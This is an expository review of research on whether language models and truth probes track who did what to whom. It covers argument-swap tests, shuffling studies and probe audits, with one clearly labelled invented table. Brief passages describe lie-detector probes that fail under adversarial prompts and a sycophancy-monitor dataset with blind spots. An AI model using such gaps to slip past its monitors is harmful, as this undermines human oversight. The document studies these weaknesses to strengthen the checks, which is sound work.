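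When Ettinger required the verb's probability to be more than 0.01 higher in the appropriate context, the figures fell to 32% and 43%. She considered this threshold generous, because the share of people who filled the blank with the verb differed by 0.233 on average between the two contexts. But the threshold is hard to meet for verbs with many plausible competitors. A model that gave a verb a probability of 0.004 in the appropriate context and 0.0005 in the other would fail despite the eightfold difference.

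BERT did worse when it had to produce the verb. Its top five predictions included people's most common answer in 27% of contexts for the smaller version and 38% for the larger one. Both versions ranked "served" first whether the waitress or the customer was the agent. In the larger version, the swap lowered the probability of "served" by 0.6, so its probability after the swap was at most 0.4 and the surprisal effect was at least 1.3 bits. The model therefore responded strongly to the swap but still ranked no other verb higher. Ettinger concluded that BERT could distinguish the word orders and that its weakness was in its knowledge of events or of what the roles imply.

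She also replaced the nouns with the generic words "one" and "other". Replacing the object lowered the larger version's top-five accuracy from 38% to 18%, and replacing the subject lowered it to 22%. The smaller version's accuracy fell from 27% to 26% and 23%, respectively, which suggests that it mostly guessed the verb from one noun rather than from both together.

### Swapping compared with other changes

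Ettinger's results leave open whether a swap is harder for a model than other changes that make a verb implausible. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, compared three kinds of change, with around a hundred sentence pairs for each:

| Condition | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| swap-arguments | "which customer the waitress served" | "which waitress the customer served" |
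| replace-argument | "which illustrator the author had hired" | "which readers the author had hired" |
| change-verb | "the hearty meal was devoured" | "the hearty meal was devouring" |

The replace-argument condition makes the verb implausible by substituting a new noun without changing the roles. The change-verb condition keeps the noun but changes its role through the verb ending, so the meal is eating rather than being eaten.

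Lee and colleagues measured surprisal effects in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, which predicts each word from the words before it, and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which predict a missing word from the words on both sides. Swapping the arguments had a smaller effect than replacing one of them. In the smallest GPT-2, swapping had no clear effect, although replacing a noun did. Changing the verb had by far the largest effect in every model.

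That large effect is weak evidence of sensitivity to roles. "Devoured" and "devouring" are different words, so their overall frequencies no longer cancel out in the comparison. A model can also reject "the meal was devouring" just because a meal is inanimate. Lee and colleagues suspected that the models relied on such cues from individual words, because the models did better in both conditions that changed a word than in the one that only rearranged the nouns.

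The researchers then trained linear probes on the verb's hidden state to predict whether the verb was plausible in its context, keeping each pair together when they split the data. In the change-verb condition, the probes were almost perfect for every model, but a probe can achieve this by using the verb's ending. When the verb stayed the same, accuracy was close to chance for the smallest GPT-2, about 70% for the medium GPT-2 and the larger BERT, and 80 to 90% for the larger RoBERTa. On swapped arguments, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from about 90% to 70% in the final layers. A surprisal test, which depends on the final layer, could therefore understate what the model computes in earlier layers.

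Lee and colleagues tested whether the smallest GPT-2 failed because it confused the subject with the object. They looked at attention, which a transformer splits among parallel units called heads, and chose the head that sent the most attention from the verb to its subject. On the swap items, this head gave the subject a weight of 0.53 in both plausible and implausible sentences, while the object got 0.18 in plausible sentences and 0.19 in implausible ones. The researchers concluded that the model probably identifies the roles but uses them poorly when it predicts the verb.

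This conclusion needs more support. The researchers selected the head because it attends to subjects, so a high weight on the subject was likely. In "which customer the waitress served", the subject is also the noun nearest the verb, so a head that attended to the nearest noun would produce the same pattern. Testing sentences in which the object is nearer the verb would distinguish the two explanations.

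### People are slow to use roles too

People show a similar weakness for a fraction of a second. About 400 milliseconds after someone reads a word, electrodes on the scalp pick up a response called the N400, which reflects how well the word fits what came before. Chow and colleagues found that the N400 to "served" was about the same whether the waitress or the customer did the serving, but changed when a noun was replaced. Yet when people filled in the blank without time pressure, their answers depended strongly on the roles. According to Lee and colleagues, the usual interpretation is that people use the meanings of the nouns immediately to predict a verb and use the roles only after a delay.

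A weak surprisal effect is therefore poor evidence that a system cannot represent who did what to whom, because people would fail the same test if researchers looked only at their early brain responses. But people do go on to use the roles, so the comparison doesn't show that the model represents them either. To compare the model more fairly with a person's considered judgement, researchers would give it the whole sentence and ask a question about it.

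The models also differ from people in the change-verb condition. People's early responses are as insensitive to "devouring" as they are to swapped nouns, whereas the models responded to it more than to any other change. Lee and colleagues infer that the models and people reach their predictions in different ways. Some of the difference may arise because "devoured" and "devouring" can be separate entries in the models' vocabulary.

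### Shuffled words and redundant order

Other research appeared to show that models hardly use word order. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers based on BERT and two related models on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in examples the classifiers had answered correctly. On five of six yes-or-no tasks, 75 to 90% of the answers stayed the same. On the sixth, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to chance.

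Often the answer should stay the same, because a review that calls a film's performances thrilling is positive in any order. Pham and colleagues also swapped two random nouns in a sentence, which is closer to a role swap, and some of the unchanged answers there are harder to justify. In one task, classifiers decide whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. After the noun swap, 87% of their answers were unchanged. Half of the pairs were not duplicates before the swap, and it would rarely make them so. Even if the classifiers kept their answer for all of these, they must still have labelled as duplicates at least 74% of the pairs that were duplicates before the swap. In a similar task with other sentence pairs, the minimum is 93%. Two random nouns aren't always an agent and a patient, so some of these labels may be right, but Pham and colleagues note that such a swap often changes the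 meaning.

One reply is that the order of a sentence is usually redundant given its words. Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, wrote a program that rearranges a bag of words until GPT-2 finds the sequence as probable as possible. They then gave BERT the original sentences from GLUE, randomly shuffled ones, and ones whose order the program had inferred:

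| Task | Original order | Random order | Inferred order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this passage answer the question? | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% |
| Is this film review positive? | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% |

Random word order lowered BERT's performance on both tasks, so BERT does use word order. Putting the words in the order the program inferred recovered much of the lost performance, although the program had no information about the original order. But the program sometimes got the roles wrong. It turned a sentence in which an essay by Mao furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin into one in which an essay by Marx and Lenin furthered a thesis of Mao.

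Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, measured this redundancy more directly. They trained a model to restore the order of scrambled sentences from Wikipedia and then tested it on 2,000 artificial ones. It recovered 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam can do the throwing, but 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John". The measure they used for each sentence was

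log₂ [q(sentence | its scrambled words) / p(sentence)],

where p is the sentence's probability under a language model and q is the probability that the reordering model gives it once it has the words. A high value means that the words largely determine the order. If the words of "Sam beats John" narrow the possibilities to that sentence and its swap, with equal probability, then q is 1/2 and exactly one bit is missing. That bit is the difference between the two claims.

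Chen and colleagues then checked how often RoBERTa gave the same answer to an original sentence and its scrambled version. Consistency rose with redundancy. Chen and colleagues call this effect "significant", but the evidence is weaker than that, because the interval around the estimate (−0.09 to 3.67) just includes zero. The relationship also varied in strength between tasks. Scrambling affected answers little for film reviews and a great deal when the model had to choose the likely cause or effect of an event.

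The redundancy reply explains why a model can score well on ordinary benchmarks with shuffled input, so such scores do not show that it ignores order. The reply is less convincing for the noun swaps, which produce a readable sentence with its own word order. Perhaps a classifier treats an odd question about cancer causing marijuana as a mistake and answers the sensible version, as a person might, but "Sam beats John" has no more sensible version.

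### Converse relations in five recent models

The models so far date from 2018 to 2020. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, August 2026) tested whether five newer open models could name the direction of a relation. Each of the 5,457 items has a sentence, such as one mentioning Niels Bohr and his son Aage, and a question with three options. For "What is the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr?" the options are "child", "father" and the unrelated "followed by". A second version of the question asks for the relation from Niels Bohr to Aage. The entity pairs come from two existing datasets, FewRel and TekGen, which label one entity the "head" and the other the "tail". In the example, Aage is the head.

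The results for FewRel with the original names appear below. Scores are macro-F1, out of 100. Macro-F1 balances false alarms against misses for each relation, then averages over the relations so that common ones don't dominate. "Described" means that each option came with a definition.

| Model | Head to tail | Tail to head | Head to tail, described | Tail to head, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
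| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.3 | 2.0 | 14.4 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9 | 2.7 | 24.9 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7 | 52.9 | 32.0 | 67.5 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 36.6 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 48.5 |

Neither direction, head to tail or tail to head, is harder in general. Averaged over models, relations and both kinds of prompt, the FewRel scores were 35 from head to tail and 54 from tail to head, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. On TekGen, the averages were 56 and 55, but for a single model and relation the two directions differed by 43 points on average, and which one scored higher varied. When Efeoglu and Paschke replaced the names with "XXX" and "YYY", the tail-to-head direction scored higher on FewRel (46 against 35) and lower on TekGen (47 against 60).

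Scores of 1 or 2 are far below what random choice among three options should produce, so ignorance alone cannot explain them. The answer key may be one cause. It gives "child" as the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr, which fits the everyday reading that Aage is Bohr's child. But the definition supplied for "child" is that the subject has the object as a child. If Aage is the subject, this makes Bohr the son, and the correct option would be "father". A model that knew who was whose father and followed the definitions would be marked wrong in both directions. We cannot tell from the scores how many errors arose this way, but Qwen2.5's jump from 2.7 to 69.6 when the options had definitions shows how much the result depends on wording.

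A fairer score would count how often a model changes its answer from "father" to "child", or the reverse, when the question changes direction. A model that does this distinguishes the directions under either reading of the labels. The results would still apply only to small models, since the largest of the five has eight billion parameters (the numbers set by training). These models' errors don't show the limits of the much larger models now in use.

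### Giving the model the fact and asking about it

Testing the model on a fact stated in the prompt avoids the ambiguous labels and separates the use of roles from the recall of facts learned in training. However, the model should not be able to succeed by copying. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes a test in which the model reads "The son of Michael is John" and then completes a sentence in the same or the reverse direction. The score is log p(correct name) − log p(wrong name), which is positive when the correct name is more likely. In the same direction, where the model only has to repeat the sentence, GPT-2 and a new design that builds a representation of each whole sentence improved at nearly the same rate during training. In the reverse direction, the new design reduced the bias towards the wrong name, a difference that testing only the same direction would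 have missed.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) tests models with prompts that state what two people eat, for example that Ruby eats the tuna and Simon the guava, followed by a question about one of them. Some prompts use the passive, which puts the food before the name. Every model tested answered all the questions in the calibration set correctly. A model has to link each person to the right food to do this, but it doesn't have to work out who is eating and what is being eaten, because the person is always the eater. Using "Ruby chased Simon" and "Simon chased Ruby" in separate prompts, and asking who did the chasing, would test the roles themselves.

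## Testing a truth probe with swapped arguments

A truth probe fitted to a model's hidden states may not detect subject and object roles, even when the model answers questions about those roles correctly. The probe learns from labelled statements and can use any feature that separates the true ones from the false. If every false statement puts a city in the wrong country, the probe can classify the statements by detecting that the city and country don't belong together, without detecting which one is inside the other.

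### Fitting the probe

To fit a truth probe, an experimenter needs labelled statements and must choose which token and layer to read the hidden state from. Marks and Tegmark chose the token and layer by experimenting on LLaMA-2, a family of models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. They gave the model two labelled examples, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and the words "This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, copied one hidden state at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

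In 13B, three groups of states had a large effect. One was at the city's name, and another was at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The third was at the end of the statement, on its last word and the full stop. Marks and Tegmark inferred that these end-of-statement states hold information about the statement as a whole, and they fitted their 13B probes to the full stop at layer 15. States at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

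The usual fitting method is logistic regression. It converts the score s = w · h + b into a probability of truth, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and chooses the weights w and the constant b that make the training labels as probable as possible. A simpler method, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, averages the hidden states of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and uses the difference as the weights:

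θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Logistic regression and the difference in means can give different directions. In an invented example with two components, let the hidden state be t(1, 0) + f(1, 1), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is an unrelated feature that equals 2 or −2. The true statements have the states (3, 2) and (−1, −2), and the false ones have (1, 2) and (−3, −2). Logistic regression gives weights proportional to (1, −1), which classify all four correctly because f cancels out. The difference in means is (2, 0). Truth varies along this direction, but f also affects the score, so the probe classifies only two of the four correctly. Marks and Tegmark correct for such interference when they test a mass-mean probe on the dataset it came from, but use the uncorrected difference on other datasets.

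A third method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. The experimenter supplies pairs of opposite statements, and the method searches for a probe whose probabilities for the two statements add up to one without both being near one half (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024, *Truth-value judgment in language models*). Marks and Tegmark paired "larger than" statements with the matching "smaller than" ones. Any feature that flips within each pair meets the method's conditions, so the pairs need to be checked as carefully as the labels for other probes.

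After fitting a probe, researchers usually test whether it transfers to statements of another kind. Marks and Tegmark fitted each probe on a random 80% of one dataset and tested it on the remaining 20% and on all their other datasets. In both the 13B and 70B models, probes fitted on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". The two datasets share almost no vocabulary, so the probes detected something more general than a topic. But a probe can also transfer by relying on a shortcut that works in both datasets.

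### Replaced and swapped falsehoods

There are two main ways to make a true statement about two things false without adding "not". The first replaces one argument, turning "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" into "The city of Tokyo is in Poland". The second swaps the arguments, turning "seventy-three is larger than fifty-eight" into "fifty-eight is larger than seventy-three".

Suppose a model computes a number, m(A, B), for how strongly two things are associated, and this number is the same in either order. It is high for Tokyo and Japan and low for Tokyo and Poland. A probe that read only m would almost perfectly separate true statements from false ones made by replacing A or B. But it would give a statement and its swapped version the same score, because m(A, B) = m(B, A).

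Marks and Tegmark made their false statements about cities by replacing the correct country with another. Each city appears in one true and one false statement, and they drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. This prevents the probe from learning, say, that statements ending in "China" are usually false. If the hidden state were just the sum of a city vector and a country vector, both vectors would contribute about equally to the true and false means, and the difference between the means would be close to zero. A probe that transfers well from this dataset therefore shows that the network has combined the city with the country, but that combination could be just a symmetric measure of their association.

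Swapping these statements would not be a fair test, for the same reason that "France is in Paris" is not. An auditor therefore has to test such a probe on another relation.

The number comparisons use swaps of the form "x is larger than y", where x and y are number words from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. These 45 numbers give 45 × 44 = 1,980 ordered pairs of different numbers, which matches the number of statements in the dataset. So every false statement is a true one with its arguments swapped. Association between the two numbers cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, because each pair appears in one of each.

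The random 80/20 split weakens this design when the probe is trained and tested on the same dataset, because about four in five test statements have their swapped partner in the training set. This can distort the accuracy in either direction. A more serious limitation is that a position-marked code for size is enough to solve the task when "larger than" is the only relation tested, as proved above. The audit should therefore include "smaller than" as well, and Marks and Tegmark made a second set of 1,980 statements with that relation.

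### Opposite directions in 13B and a common one in 70B

In a position-marked code, swapping the arguments has the same effect whichever relation is used. The order that makes "larger" true makes "smaller" false, so if the difference in means is d for "larger", it is −d for "smaller". If a probe fitted on one set ranked that set's swapped pairs correctly, it would rank every swapped pair in the other set incorrectly.

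This is roughly the pattern that Marks and Tegmark saw in 13B. They used principal component analysis to plot the hidden states along the two directions in which the states varied most. True and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In 7B, the states grouped by surface features, such as whether the statement contained "eighty". In 70B, true and false statements separated along the same direction for both relations, which a position-marked code cannot produce. Principal component analysis does not use the labels, so a probe that memorised pairs cannot explain this result either. For these numbers and these two relations, 70B evidently combines the order of the arguments with the relation.

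13B may still do so to some extent, because the plots show only the strongest variation and the effect of order could hide a weaker feature. Marks and Tegmark make the same point about features in general. If a prominent feature correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another, true and false statements will appear to separate in opposite directions in the two datasets, even if the model also represents a feature that correlates with truth in both.

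The transfer results suggest that 13B has such a feature. Fitting a mass-mean probe on "larger" and "smaller" together cancels the position-marked contributions d and −d, exactly on the full data and approximately on a random 80% of it. If nothing else distinguished true comparisons from false ones, the probe would have almost no signal left to transfer. But on 13B, this probe was over 95% accurate on the Spanish words.

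### Association and text probability

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent "close association" before it represents truth. They added "not" to statements about cities, so that "The city of Paris is not in France" is false although Paris and France are closely associated. In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction from false to true statements in the negated set was opposite to that in the original set, as expected if those layers represent association. The two directions were roughly at right angles in the middle layers and eventually aligned, which may mean that later layers represent something closer to truth.

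A truth probe might also be detecting how probable a sentence is as text. For the statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability that 70B gave to the text was 0.85. For their negations it was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country. To test this, Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on passages with no factual claim, each ending in either the model's most probable next token or its hundredth most probable. These probes did well on the Spanish words, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. The truth probes must therefore use something besides text probability, at least in these models. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested a probe fitted on Marks and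 Tegmark's cities, Spanish words and their negations, using prompts that made false answers more probable than true ones. The probe had a 98% chance of scoring a random true answer above a random false one in Llama 3.3 70B and 96% in Gemma 3 27B, but only 59% in Gemma 4 31B.

Negated statements are a good control for association, but they do not replace a swap. Consider a probe that labels a statement true if its arguments are associated and it lacks "not", or if they are unassociated and it contains "not". It gets all of these right:

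- "Paris is in France" (associated, no "not"): true
- "Paris is not in France" (associated, "not"): false
- "Paris is in Japan" (unassociated, no "not"): false
- "Paris is not in Japan" (unassociated, "not"): true

The same rule labels both "Philip II of Macedon is the father of Alexander the Great" and "Alexander the Great is the father of Philip II of Macedon" as true. So a probe can handle negation perfectly without any information about which name is the subject and which is the object.

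### What moving the hidden state shows

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their directions affect what the model answers. They gave the model a statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:", and added the probe's direction to the hidden states at the end of the statement. They scaled the added vector so that, as measured by the probe, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. To make true statements look false, they subtracted the vector.

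The table gives the results for mass-mean probes. A value of 0 means the change had no effect on the answer, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

| Probe fitted on | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
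| "larger" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Logistic regression gave weaker effects in 13B. For the cities, its direction scored 0.13 and 0.19, although it classified the Spanish words about as well as the mass-mean probe did. The effects may be weaker because, as in the invented example above, weights that avoid interference from an unrelated feature need not point along the direction in which truth varies.

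The two rows for comparisons are the most informative about roles. Marks and Tegmark were surprised that adding "smaller" made the direction less effective in 13B, since it had made the probe more accurate, and they left the result unexplained. We can write the difference in means as t + o for "larger" and t − o for "smaller", where t is the part that the two relations share and o is the part that points in opposite directions. The probe fitted on both sets uses their average, t, while the probe fitted on "larger" alone uses t + o. If the effects are roughly additive, o accounts for about 0.45 of the 0.71 in one column and 0.26 of the 0.79 in the other.

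A direction can influence a model's verdict without tracking truth. The direction o cannot represent truth, because it is associated with true statements for "larger" and with false ones for "smaller", yet it seems to push the 13B model towards calling Spanish translations true. In the 70B model the two rows are nearly identical, as we would expect if o is small there. The direction from improbable and probable text also changes the answers a good deal, even though it classifies some of the datasets worse than chance.

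This experiment also used false statements made by replacement, in which a Spanish word was given the wrong English meaning. To test whether the same directions control the model's true-or-false judgments when these depend on which item is the subject and which is the object, an experimenter would add the directions to the model's activations as it processes statements such as "fifty-eight is larger than seventy-three".

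### A million statements without a swap

Larger datasets have not removed the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (October 2026), Wu and Wei built a truth dataset of 1,151,844 statements from Wikidata, covering 37 relations, and fitted probes on 20 models with up to a million labels. They measured error as 1 minus the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the Qwen2.5 models, the error of a probe that reads every layer and token fell from 0.18 at half a billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion.

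Wu and Wei made each false statement with an object that is true of some other subject in the same relation. For example, they replaced "United States Army" with "United States Marine Corps" in "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army". They dropped facts whose subject and object share a word, and they kept each relation entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so the probe had to generalise to new relations. These precautions left some spelling cues. For given names, a classifier that was given one statement at a time reached 0.85 on the ranking measure, where guessing gives 0.5.

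Every false statement still replaces the object. Most of the 37 relations require this because swapping their arguments would produce nonsense, such as an army serving in a person. But the arguments are usually of the same kind in "The father of A is B", "A follows B" and "A is followed by B", so they could be swapped. The last two relations are also converses, so Wu and Wei could have made a four-sentence test from the facts they already had, but they changed only the object there too. The low error of 0.056 is good evidence that larger models make mismatched pairs easier to detect, but a probe that measured association could achieve the same error and still be at chance on swaps.

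Their dataset on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever a user claims, has the same gap. They took its facts from the truth dataset and had a user assert either the true or the replaced version. The training data for a monitor built on these conversations therefore includes no examples of a chatbot agreeing that the son is the father.

### How a truth direction could arise without roles

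*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives an account in which a model could develop a truth direction without representing who does what to whom.

They start from the claim that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked about 2.1% of the events they were certain about as not having happened. Two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as they would by chance. So once a text contains a false claim, a model can predict the rest better by relying less on the facts it has learned.

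Ravfogel and colleagues built a small transformer to study this incentive. Each training example has two subjects, each followed by an attribute. The attributes are either both correct or both random. In one experiment, a single-layer model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps. True and false examples became linearly separable only after about 7,500 steps, at about the same time as the model became less confident after a false first attribute.

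The mechanism works by cancellation. The simplest version of the model learns to turn a subject into "minus this subject, plus its correct attribute", and an attribute into "the subject it belongs to, minus this attribute". With all the strengths set to 1, the capitals France–Paris and France–Rome give

- France, Paris: (−France + Paris) + (France − Paris) = 0
- France, Rome: (−France + Paris) + (Italy − Rome) = −France + Paris + Italy − Rome

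The true pair contributes nothing, and the false pair contributes four components with a squared length of 4. The model then rescales each state to a standard length. After a true pair, the rest of the state takes up more of that length, which a linear probe can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the rescaling, no linear probe can separate the two classes in this simplest version.

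This mechanism works without representing which token is the subject and which is the attribute. The model adds the contributions of the two tokens and of the vectors that mark their positions, so the total is the same in either order. "France, Paris" and "Paris, France" would therefore produce identical states at a later token that both orders share. The model's training data contains no such swaps, because subjects and attributes come from separate vocabularies. If the same names could fill either place, as with fathers and sons, the sums for "Philip, Alexander" and "Alexander, Philip" would still be equal, and the truth direction would not distinguish them.

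Ravfogel and colleagues say this is probably not the only mechanism. Larger models have many layers and can attend differently to different positions, so they could compute whether a relation matches its arguments in the order given. The 70B results on numbers show that at least one model does something like this. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained ordinary small transformers on English facts and found the same two phases, but they made those false statements by replacing the attribute. Their account therefore removes one argument for expecting a truth direction to reflect roles. Swapped falsehoods are also probably rare in ordinary text, in which case training may do little to make the direction sensitive to them.

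### Auditing a probe

The audit takes an existing probe and finds out whether its verdicts depend on roles.

1. Classify the false statements in the training data. For each one, check whether swapping its arguments gives a true statement. Count the replaced, swapped and negated falsehoods separately. If none are swapped, the probe's accuracy on similar data carries no information about roles.

2. Collect new facts with an asymmetric relation and arguments of the same kind. Fathers and sons work well. Fathers and daughters do not, because "Elizabeth II is the father of George VI" gives itself away by gender. Drop pairs whose names reveal the answer, such as those with "Senior" and "Junior". Ask the model about each fact in both directions to check that it knows it.

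3. Write each fact in six ways. Three of them are "Philip II is the father of Alexander" (true), "Philip II is the father of Mozart" (replaced) and "Alexander is the father of Philip II" (swapped). The other three state the corresponding claims with "is a son of". The replaced versions show whether the probe works on this relation at all.

4. Give the model each sentence on its own. Schouten and colleagues found that earlier sentences affect truth probes even when they are irrelevant, so a pair in one prompt could contaminate itself.

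5. Apply the probe without refitting it, at the same token and layer. Start with the ranking score, because a threshold may not carry over to new statements. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, subtract the average state from their data before applying a probe. This moves both scores in a pair by the same amount, so it cannot change which is higher.

6. Record how probable the model finds each sentence, and report separately the pairs whose swapped version is the more probable one. Otherwise a probe that detects familiar wording could pass.

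The following ranking scores, in percent, are invented.

| What the probe detects | True against replaced | True against swapped, "father" | True against swapped, "son" | True against swapped, where the false one is more probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| association | 97 | 51 | 49 | 50 |
| whether the older person comes first | 52 | 98 | 3 | 51 |
| text probability | 94 | 81 | 79 | 5 |
| truth, including roles | 96 | 95 | 94 | 92 |

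The first probe would look excellent in a study that used only replaced falsehoods, as would the second in a study that used only swapped sentences with "father". The second probe's two swap scores average about 50%, which could be mistaken for guessing, so the auditor should report each relation separately. The third probe's flaw is the hardest to detect, because the probe scores well above chance in every column except the last.

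The auditor can add a symmetric relation, such as "is married to", as a control.

If the probe fails, the auditor can train a new one on data that includes swapped falsehoods, using both relations, and test it on people who were not in the training data. If the new probe succeeds, the hidden states separate true claims from swapped ones, and the original probe missed this because its training data did not require the distinction. If the new probe also fails even though the model answers the questions correctly, the auditor can next try other layers and a quadratic probe, and look directly for a representation of the subject and object roles.

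## Looking for subject and object roles in hidden states

Researchers can look for subject and object roles by comparing hidden states with the known grammar of the sentences, without testing whether a claim is true. They have done this in three ways. Syntactic probes measure the distance, and sometimes the direction, between the states of two words. Role classifiers label a noun as a subject or an object based on its state. Similarity measures compare the states of two whole sentences.

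Even if each instrument worked perfectly, they would respond differently to a role swap and to a passive paraphrase, which reverses the nouns but keeps the agent and patient:

| Instrument | What it reads | Does a swap change the result? | Does a passive paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| structural probe | distance between two words | no | no |
| polar probe | distance and direction between two words | yes | yes |
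| subject–object classifier | one noun | yes | yes |
| similarity that follows meaning | two whole sentences | yes | no |

A record of who did what to whom should show the pattern in the last row. The polar probe and the classifier detect grammatical subjects and objects, so finding the agent also requires knowing whether the sentence is active or passive.

### Distances between words

Linguists often draw the grammar of a sentence as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "the cat chased the dog", the verb is at the top, both nouns depend on it, and each "the" depends on its noun. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

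Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in hidden states. Their structural probe is a matrix B, which multiplies the difference between the states of two words, hᵢ and hⱼ. The probe's distance is the squared length of the result:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

They chose B to bring these values as close as possible to the tree distances in sentences that people had parsed. For a new sentence, the probe's tree is the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. They chose a second matrix so that the squared length of a word's transformed state approximates its depth, the number of links between the word and the top of the tree. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT and an older model called ELMo, but not for baselines. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows that the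 method fails on word vectors that ignore context.

Neither distance nor depth tells the subject from the object. Suppose that, after multiplication by B, "chased" is at (0, 0), the subject is at (1, 0) and the object is at (0, 1). The squared distance from each noun to the verb is 1, and the squared distance between the nouns is 2, which are exactly the tree distances. The depths are also right, at 0 for the verb and 1 for each noun. Now swap the cat and the dog. They trade coordinates, and every distance and depth stays the same. (The example also shows why squaring helps. The ordinary distance between the nouns would be about 1.41, although they are two links apart.)

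The probe's distances can still show some of who did what. In "the chef who ran to the store was out of food", the chef is one link from "was" and the store is four links away, so the tree shows that the chef was out of food. But "the dog that chased the cat slept" and "the dog that the cat chased slept" have the same tree distances between their words, so the distances show that the dog slept but not whether the cat is the agent or the patient of the chasing.

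### Directions between words

In the example with coordinates, the directions contain the missing information. The step from the verb to the subject is (1, 0), and the step to the object is (0, 1). Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues built a "polar probe" that uses both distance and direction in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024). Like the structural probe, it multiplies the difference between two states by a matrix. During training, the researchers also required links of the same type, such as verb–subject, to point along the same line, and links of different types to be at right angles.

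To classify a new link, the polar probe compares its direction with the average direction of each type. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point opposite ways, and 0 if they are at right angles. The probe assigns the link the type whose cosine has the largest absolute value, and the sign of that cosine shows which of the two words depends on the other.

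The researchers tested the polar probe on layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with sentences from blogs, emails and reviews. On average across link types, two links of the same type were better aligned than two links of different types 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the structural probe and 80% for the hidden states without any probe. A polar probe trained on a randomly initialised model scored 50%, so the probe did not create the pattern by itself. The polar probe correctly identified the existence, type and direction together for 70.2% of links in BERT, 62.9% in Llama 2 and 60.6% in Mistral.

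These figures cover every type of link, and many types are easy to tell apart. Diego-Simón and colleagues explain the 80% for raw hidden states by noting that different links join different classes of words. For example, one link joins "the" to a noun, while another joins a noun to a verb. Subjects and objects are harder to tell apart because both are usually nouns attached to a verb. They point in different directions in the researchers' plots, but the sentences come from ordinary text, where subjects are more often people and usually come before the verb. Either clue could explain the difference. A swap test would remove the first. To weaken the second, an experimenter would need sentences whose object also comes before the verb, such as "it was the dog that the cat chased".

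Word position misleads these probes. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the structural and polar probes on 80,000 artificial sentences. Adding adverbs to move the subject three words away from its verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nouns next to the verb, such as "cat" in "the mouse by the cat moves", also misled the probes. Because this error treats the cat as the subject, an experimenter might conclude that the model fails to represent roles when the probe is at fault. Word predictability had little effect, and overall both probes were still far more accurate than the baselines.

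A structural probe's distances can also contain information that its training did not ask for. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, fitted structural probes to 13 open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then compared three questions:

- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

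The pronoun and the verb of eating are one link apart in all three trees. But in most layers of every model, the probe put them farther apart in the second question than in the first, and closer together in the third. The changes were about 5 to 20% of the distance in the first question.

The third question has "he" where the others have the object form "him", so the pronoun could cause some of the effect. To rule out such cues, Chen and Chin kept the words the same and replaced the hidden state of the main verb with its state from another version. In 8 of the 13 models, this moved two of the probe's distances in opposite directions, as their linguistic theory predicts.

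A structural probe could give subjects and objects slightly different distances from the verb, even though both are equally far from it in the parse tree. That difference alone would be poor evidence of roles, because the probes are known to be sensitive to word distance. In "the cat chased the dog", "cat" is next to the verb and "dog" is two words away.

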